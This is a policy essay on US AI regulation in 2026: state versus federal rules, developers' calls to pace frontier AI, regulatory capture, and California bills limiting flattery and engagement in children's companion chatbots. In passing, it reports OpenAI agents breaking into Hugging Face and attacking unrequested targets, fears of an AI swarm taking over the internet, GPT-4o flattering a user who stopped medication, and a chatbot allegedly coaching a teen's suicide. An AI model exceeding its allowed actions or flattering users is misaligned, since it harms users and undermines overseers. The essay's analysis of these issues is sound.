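In the US, opponents of strict rules object most often to the number of different state laws. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. According to a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a small company has to take engineers off its product whenever a new state law requires a change. If complying costs $1 million a year, that is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million, but about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

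Leading the Future, a super PAC network that a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman help fund, also campaigns against a patchwork of state laws. These laws can impose conflicting requirements. At a December 2026 debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, cited laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

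Most state AI bills fail, so the number introduced is less alarming than it sounds. Ramaswamy and Perault counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026 (*The Evidence Gap*, 2026). In 2025, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 bills that CCIA counted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

There is little good evidence on what the enacted laws cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which he assumed rather than measured. Ramaswamy and Perault, who both work for a16z, concede that courts weighing such laws rarely have systematic data on either costs or benefits. Better data could settle how large the burden is.

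Many bills also exempt small companies. Utah's HB 286 would have applied only to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties would have applied only to those earning at least $500 million a year. The White House still told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Concern about small firms' compliance costs cannot explain much of that opposition.

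Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to distrust such exemptions. Ball is a policy researcher who later worked in the Trump White House. He points out that frontier AI advances quickly, so a computing threshold that covers only the largest companies today will eventually cover smaller ones. A revenue threshold largely avoids this problem, and a16z itself proposes to exempt less powerful models from the disclosure duties it supports.

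The firm may sincerely care about start-ups, but it has interests beyond theirs. It owns part of OpenAI, and Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, points out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

Critics also object that if Congress overrides state laws without passing its own, nobody makes any rules. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but by the end of November 2026 its attempts at pre-emption consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), none of which is a statute.

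a16z does propose a federal law. States would keep the power to punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and Congress would take the lead in regulating how companies develop models. But the main new duty for developers of base models would be to publish basic facts, such as a model's developer, release date and purpose. A government office might test models for dangerous abilities, but the plan would not require developers to test their own.

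Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said at the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Congress could do this with a federal floor, which would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Companies would still face different rules in states with stricter laws. The choice between uniformity and local protection depends partly on who should decide how much risk a state's residents take, which is a question of values.

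### Open models and the race with China

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a significant slowdown, arguing that the US must not give up its lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Sacks added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. On this view, a strict American rule would leave a less accountable government in control of equally dangerous AI.

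How much a rule would help China depends on how long it delays American developers. If they are six months ahead, a testing requirement that delays them by two months once leaves them with a four-month lead, but one that delays them by two months every year eliminates the lead in three years if their Chinese rivals don't slow down. China also regulates its own developers, and has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

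Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with the most urgent form of the argument, that regulation would give China time to catch up. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and objected only to their asking for regulation first. A voluntary three-month pause would give Chinese developers as much time as a compulsory one.

Some rules meant to keep America ahead are strict. Since 2022 the US has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI. Members of both parties pushed for tighter controls in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A politician who cared only about beating China might therefore support more regulation of chip companies and less of AI developers.

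Meta has used the competition with China to defend open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that closed models would concentrate power in a few companies and do little to keep the technology from China, whose spies could steal the models anyway. He also acknowledged a commercial motive. Meta wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's models, and it doesn't depend on selling access to its own.

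Strict duties to prevent misuse are especially hard for developers of open models to meet, because they can't monitor or recall a copy on somebody else's computer. But this lack of control also makes open models riskier. Ball notes that a malicious user can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change as models improved. Zuckerberg himself wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

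### Other incumbents and private regulators

Critics of the AI industry worry that it will capture its regulator, but Ball is at least as worried that other industries and professions will. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. If a single agency regulated general-purpose AI, they would all know where to press for rules that protect their own work. As an example of such a rule, Ball cites a Nevada bill that would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's work.

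His example came from a legislature, so professions can evidently seek protection without an AI agency. They may also be right to seek it. A lawyer who insists on checking a contract that a chatbot wrote protects her fee, but she may also catch a mistake that would make her client lose a house. Whether requiring this check serves the public depends on how often it finds errors and how much it costs, both of which can be measured.

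Ball rejects the view that the law can leave developers alone and punish only the people who misuse AI. Under that approach, if AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little duty to prevent more.

Ball proposes private regulators instead. The government would license and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. That body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency and to be less exposed to Congress's habit of underfunding regulators. They would also compete with one another, so a bad one could lose its clients.

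Competition could make the regulators lenient, however. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which agencies rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they rely on the government to spot a lax regulator, which requires some of the expertise he doubts it can maintain.

Supporters of light rules also disagree about the protection from lawsuits. Sacks counts on product liability to keep developers careful and objects to any approval process that would replace it. Ball would shield developers from part of that liability in exchange for inspection. In the model above, this lowers the owner's share of the harm, so it helps the public only if the inspectors prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

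Neither Ball's plan nor punishing misuse deals well with developers who train AI for a harmful objective. When a developer trains a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention, there may be no criminal user to punish. Ball designed his plan mainly to prevent physical injury and loss of property, though legislators could extend it to other harms. Existing consumer-protection law, which a16z wants to keep, might apply if a court found the design unfair or deceptive, but probably only after many teenagers had used the chatbot.

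## Developers who ask to be regulated: coordination or protection from rivals

In 2026 several AI companies asked governments for strict rules, even though they were among the companies such rules would restrict most. They say they can't easily slow down alone, because they would lose customers and investors to competitors. Critics suspect they want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

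### The calls of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including some senior executives. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future", according to a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

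OpenAI soon asked for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including some it had not endorsed before.

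Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

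His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

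Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct, and pointed to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

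The two governments that mattered most, those of the US and China, were not interested. Within three days, President Trump had called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

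Amodei was still asking Congress for a law on 30 November, when he published a second essay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles he proposed:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third party would test models, and officials could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
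- Outside evaluators would have near-employee access at every frontier developer.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities.

He had a better chance of a hearing by then, because the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

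### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why a selfish company might want such a law. Two developers each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each developer's payoff, in invented units, combines its profit with the share of the danger it expects to bear.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 6 each | Company 1, rival 8 |
| **Company goes fast** | Company 8, rival 1 | 3 each |

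Going fast raises a company's payoff whatever its rival does, from 6 to 8 if the rival is careful and from 1 to 3 if the rival also goes fast. Both companies therefore go fast and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a label that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the developers in July.

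Now suppose a law makes both companies careful, and that complying costs each of them *c*. Each company prefers the law if

6 − c > 3,

which means that *c* must be less than 3. Both would accept a law that cost them 2 each and fight one that cost them 4. The law also has to cover both. A company that had to be careful while its rival went fast would get 1 − c, so it would rather have no law at all. And the penalty for breaking the law has to be more than 2 + c, because a company that breaks it gains 2 by going fast, whatever the other one does, and also saves the cost of complying.

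The companies might manage without a law if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to go fast for ever after that. Let *d* be what a payoff in the next round is worth today, as a fraction of its full value. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

6 / (1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d / (1 − d),

which works out as *d* ≥ 0.4. Most companies care about the future at least that much. But the calculation assumes that there will always be another round and that each company can see when the other cheats. Recursive self-improvement threatens both assumptions. A company that expects one breakthrough to settle the race has no later rounds to protect, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far a developer has automated its research. The New Indian Express article contrasts this with arms control, where satellites can count missiles.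 From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering questions about recipes. This is why Amodei put evaluators first in his plan.

Real developers are also unequal. A leader that expected 7 from the race would turn down a law that gave it 6. But a law that slowed everyone down might preserve the leader's advantage and so be worth more than 6 to it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for customers and investors makes the worst outcomes more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

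The same payoffs could describe two shops deciding whether to keep their prices high. Each shop gains by undercutting the other, but both lose when both cut prices, so both would welcome a law that banned discounts, even though their customers would not. Companies may therefore want help to escape competition whether or not the public would benefit. The public benefit depends on whether the race does outsiders more harm than good, and supporters of light rules disagree with Amodei about that.

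### Why the companies can't just agree among themselves

Under US competition law, any agreement between rivals to produce less is suspect. Lawyers at the law firm Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good.

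The danger depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. According to a Lawfare article, the scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself, because the law targets agreements. But a promise that any company can drop at will is also the least useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

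Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start making its safety work more credible. A company can admit evaluators on its own and, to some extent, slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But no company can make its competitors slow down. In September Amodei wrote that regulation would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). By November he was comparing AI to aviation and medicines, where compliance is compulsory, because a single careless developer could endanger everyone (Diario TI's *Amodei pide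 leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

Laws can also solve a commitment problem between companies that depend on each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. When the regulator set suitable safety standards for both, each could rely on the other's effort, and both safety and performance improved. Weak standards for the specialist alone could make the technology less safe than no standards at all. This is a reason to be wary of regulating only how people use AI, though the result comes from a theoretical model.

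However, an American law would not stop Chinese developers. The New Indian Express article describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips does not end it. Amodei relies heavily on chip controls, which might still gain time by slowing the laggard.

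### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's example at least partly answers Trump's question. The company came to support a rule that would shrink and eventually close one of its profitable businesses, though it did not ask for a rule that would bankrupt it.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for years afterward. It looked for substitutes during the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new American rules began to seem unlikely. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont dropped its opposition to limits the following year. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later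 amendments phased out nearly all production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. The likely substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal and plentiful. A producer that switched alone would have lost sales to those that did not. An international limit created a market for the substitutes, and DuPont had the laboratories to develop them. The US had also banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European producers kept much of that trade, so a treaty would bring foreign competitors under similar limits. DuPont also got only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs.

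The episode fits the two-company game, since DuPont accepted a limit once it applied to everyone. It also shows that a rule can serve both the public and the companies that support it. But DuPont's support came 12 years after the first warning, and only when the company could expect to sell something else. AI developers have no safer substitute ready for their main product. Anthropic does have expensive safety teams and outside evaluators, and it would gain an advantage from a law that made its rivals pay for the same things.

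### Stigler's theory and the complaint about open models

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In his account, established companies gain more when the state keeps newcomers out or restricts substitutes for their product than when it subsidizes them, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier to start since it was created in 1938.

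A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If a testing requirement costs a leading developer $1 billion but drives out a rival, and the rival's customers then bring the leader $2 billion in profit, the leader gains $1 billion overall.

Critics of the 2026 proposals see both of Stigler's methods in them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers oligopolies that wanted to bend competition rules, "a cartel by any other name". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep later entrants out. He also complained that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI.

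A business that can run a free open model on its own computers has less reason to pay Anthropic for access to Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could afford compulsory independent tests, and cited Amodei's statement to senators that open models were going down "a very dangerous path". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a handful of companies would not solve AI safety behind closed doors. But he did not reject the whole plan, and said Hugging Face had asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

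The leading developers differ on open models. OpenAI signed a letter defending open models in July, and Lehane wrote that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Anthropic didn't sign but, as Willison noted, published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei stressed the risk of misuse but said the company had never advocated a ban. A testing rule could still work much like a ban on the most powerful open models, because their developers have little control over downloaded copies.

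The accusation that the plan would crush start-ups is weaker. Both Amodei and Lehane want the rules to apply only to the few companies at the frontier. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the extra costs, according to another article in Lawfare. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, could all afford to comply. The exemption helps a company less if it is growing towards the frontier, because it would have to start meeting the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

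### Safety work as a way to avoid stricter law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) worry about rules that are too weak. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between companies using technology to avoid an existing law and companies trying to change what the law will be. Wu studied how the makers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright law.

Yew and Judge apply the first idea to tools for protecting privacy. In a consultation on the EU's AI Act, for example, Google said developers should prioritize such tools, and that this would make it hard to show that they complied with draft requirements on datasets. Encrypting data may protect users and also prevent regulators from examining it.

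Yew and Judge's second group includes safety tests. Developers have told officials that the science of testing AI is too young for detailed laws. OpenAI made a version of this point in 2023, and Amodei made another in 2024. The developers also design the tests, promise to add safeguards if a model does badly, and become the experts officials consult. Yew and Judge argue that this steers regulators towards voluntary standards. They make a similar argument about open models, whose developers can use openness to win legal exemptions, so their criticism also applies to some of Anthropic's opponents.

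The paper does not claim that the safety techniques fail. It also doesn't show that they changed what officials decided, so it describes how capture could happen without establishing that it has. The evaluators of 2026 would fit this account if governments accepted them in place of public inspectors. According to the American Conservative article, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and a contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy.

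But Amodei asked for a law as well as voluntary measures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid legislation. But saying it carried little risk while the president opposed any slowdown, and it will carry more if the new Congress takes up a bill.

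### How to tell the two motives apart

A company would ask for rules whether it sincerely wanted to coordinate or wanted to protect itself, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive. Better evidence is which rules it supports and how much they would burden it compared with its rivals.

Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits counts in his favour. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a narrow form of pre-emption. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and said that companies that obeyed it should still pay for harm caused by their carelessness. Neither position helps Anthropic more than its rivals, and both could cost it a lot. But he also asked for tighter chip controls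 on China and a crackdown on rivals who train their models on the outputs of American ones. Those measures might be wise, but they would burden Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic.

The proposed waiting period could set back the leading developer or protect it, depending on which models the law covers. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead. If the law applied only to models that were much better than any other in the world, Anthropic would have to wait and a rival that was catching up would not. A 75-day wait could then use up most of the lead, though Anthropic could continue other research. But if the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, a rival making a big jump to catch up would have to wait too, and the gap might never close. A company could endorse a waiting period in public and then lobby for whichever definition suited it.

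Most of the proposals also leave details to be decided, such as who pays the evaluators, which incidents developers must report, how large the fines are and how fast the revenue threshold rises. Thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. He also thinks the evaluators have so far had less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The amendments a company proposes to a particular bill are therefore better evidence of its motives than its essays.

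These rules would leave a large gap even if the developers campaigning for them were entirely sincere. Amodei's five principles cover testing, outside access, the speed of development and the power to stop dangerous models, and Lehane's national framework covers similar topics. Neither would directly limit what a developer may train an ordinary chatbot to do. A company could support every one of them and still oppose a law against training chatbots to keep people talking.

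## The closest test: rules on what chatbots for children may be optimised for

Companion chatbots hold long, personal conversations with their users, often as a pretend friend or partner. In 2025 and 2026 California's legislators tried to limit what companies could optimise these chatbots for when the user was a child. The limits would have applied to every company offering companion chatbots and might have reduced the time children spent on them. The dispute over them is therefore the closest available test of whether AI's owners resist rules on what their systems are optimised for.

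### How approval becomes flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew the update four days later because it flattered people too much. When one user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were going through a spiritual awakening, the chatbot replied that it was proud of them, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the first of the bills.

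OpenAI later blamed the way it had combined its rewards. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI didn't test specifically for flattery before release, and early users seemed to like the update.

A small example shows how an extra reward can tip the balance. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings with weight *w*, training favours flattery when

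0.6 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.4w,

which means that *w* is above 0.8. A developer could raise the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 with no wish to flatter anyone and get a flatterer.

A company that tracks only satisfaction and repeat use may mistake a chatbot's flattery for an improvement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes a study by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering conversation left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

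### What AB 1064 would have banned

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February 2025, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. An earlier version covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Amendments in the state senate then removed several provisions that opponents disliked and limited the bill to companion chatbots and a closed list of harms. Its supporters said they accepted the cuts partly because California was short of money.

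The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six things. Four were specific harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. The other two came close to rules on objectives:

- Putting "validation of the user’s beliefs, preferences, or desires" ahead of getting the facts right or keeping the child safe.
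- "Optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes the companion chatbot’s required safety guardrails".

The engagement clause would still have let a company train a chatbot to prolong conversations, as long as this did not override the bill's other five limits. The validation clause would have restricted training more, because it specified which of two goals companies had to put first.

The bill's standard was very strict, because a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations is still capable of giving it. At ten million conversations a week, it would give about ten such answers. The state could have sought $25,000 for each violation. If a court counted each dangerous answer as a violation, the penalties would total about $13 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But the bill banned making an unsafe chatbot available to a child, so a court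 might have counted each child as a violation. With a million young users, the theoretical maximum would have been $25 billion. Families could also have sued for punitive damages.

### The campaign against it

The trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, led a coalition against the bill. The coalition argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose AI, and that developers could comply only by barring everyone under 18. It asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus, or answer coldly when a child asked if a sick parent would die. It also pointed out that advice on healthy eating could encourage an undisclosed eating disorder. In its *Floor Alert* (2025), CCIA added that the bill would probably violate children's constitutional right to receive information, and cited the Supreme Court's rejection of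 a California law on violent video games.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected in July to the definition and to the cost of annual reports (StateScoop, *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*). After the bill passed, it ran social media advertisements urging people to ask Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it (Los Angeles Times, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit*, 2025). Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's Californian AI bills, by a campaign group's count (Castanet, *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*), but nobody has separated out the amount they spent on AB 1064.

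Some of the objections are well founded. Read literally, the validation clause did cover Santa Claus, and the legislature's analysts agreed that the definition included some general-purpose chatbots. They wanted it to, because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has its own rules of behaviour. It might not have met AB 1064's standard, but it showed that a developer can set different priorities for younger users. This undermines the coalition's claim that nobody could separate a chatbot for children from the model underneath it.

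The coalition's statement to legislators criticised the validation clause at length but never mentioned the engagement clause. The companies may have disliked a limit on engagement but preferred not to argue against it in public. They may also have worried much more about lawsuits and the strict standard, and would have fought the bill even if it had not addressed objectives.

### The veto and the law Newsom signed instead

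AB 1064 passed the state senate by 31 votes to 6 and the assembly by 60 to 8, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He called the behaviour it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. He said teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill the next year.

His reason was also the coalition's main argument. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The governor was certainly an easier target for the companies than the legislature, which had passed the bill by large majorities. His veto was also likely to stand, because the legislature has not overridden one for more than 40 years. But Newsom could have reached the same view by reading the bill. The prospect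 of heavy liability can lead a company to exclude children. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced a ban on under-18s later that month after families sued it. Bauer-Kahan replied that her bill would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

Hours before the veto, Newsom had signed a milder bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a plan for handling talk of suicide, to tell children that they are talking to AI, and to remind them every three hours to take a break. Companies must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

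An early version of SB 243 would have gone further by requiring companies to try to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement. Legislators dropped that provision before the final vote. A company can follow the law as signed and still choose among its models based on how long children spend talking to them.

### OpenAI's ballot measure and its coalition

Californians can put a law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. In the weeks after the veto, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot measure to restore AB 1064's protections. OpenAI responded with its own measure. In January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Steyer called it "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation’s history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California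 Measure* (2026).

Common Sense Media and OpenAI said the measure would require age checks and parental controls, ban advertising aimed at children, and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance (Common Sense Media, 2026). A ban on creating dependency would limit one way of holding a child's attention, but a company could still use others.

Several advocacy groups opposed the joint measure in an open letter, saying among other things that it would shield AI companies from liability. They also thought the legislature was the better place to write such a law. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold in February, and it never reached the voters.

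OpenAI then pledged $10 million to a new political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and was its only funder as of April 2026. Some of the children's groups the coalition approached said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. The coalition's policy priorities were fairly uncontroversial, so the groups' complaint was mainly about concealment. A legislator who saw a long list of children's charities might have thought the ideas had broad independent support, even though one company was paying for the campaign.

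### What changed in Adam's Law

The next legislative attempt was SB 1119, also by Padilla and named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. In June 2026 the bill still had a clause on objectives. It required companies to prevent excessive sycophancy, which it defined as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The version that Newsom signed on 10 September instead bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

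| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 in June 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimising engagement** | Banned if it overrides the safety limits | Part of the definition of sycophancy | No mention |
| **Flattery** | Validation may not come before accuracy or safety | Banned if it serves engagement and is likely to impair the child's autonomy | Banned if out of proportion to the context |
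| **Time limits a parent can change** | None | One hour at a time, two hours a day | One hour at a time, two hours a day |
| **Independent audits** | None | Every year | Generally by 2029, then every two years |
| **Damages for a harmed child** | Actual and punitive | Actual and punitive | Actual only |

The bill became weaker in other ways too. The June version would have given academic researchers a way to access the audit data, but the final law does not. The June version would also have required companies to alert a linked parent by default if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, this duty applies only to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and a company can meet it by connecting the child to a crisis line instead. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't need audits until 2032.

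Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Companies must now switch off push notifications by default, whereas the June version banned them only during certain hours. The final text also bars a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

Legislators made these changes in the last two rounds of amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates to 17 and 28 August. No public source shows who asked for the reference to engagement to be removed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom in the last week of August, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. The amendments of 28 August narrowed families' right to sue. It is unclear whether Altman had any part in them, and a person familiar with the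 matter denied that he and Newsom had spoken directly that week.

Another reason to prefer the final wording is that it may make the ban on flattery easier to enforce. Under the June clause, a prosecutor would have had to show that the flattery mainly served engagement and was likely to impair a child's judgement. Proving the first point might have required internal records of how the company trained the chatbot. Under the final law, the prosecutor can rely on the conversation itself. However, the final law leaves companies free to train for engagement in other ways, such as by making a chatbot funnier or having it end each answer with a question.

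The time limits partly make up for that. A company gains nothing from training a chatbot to keep a child talking for three hours if the service has to stop after one. But a child who now uses it for 20 minutes a day could use it six times as long before reaching the daily limit, and parents can raise the limit.

### Which duties the companies accepted

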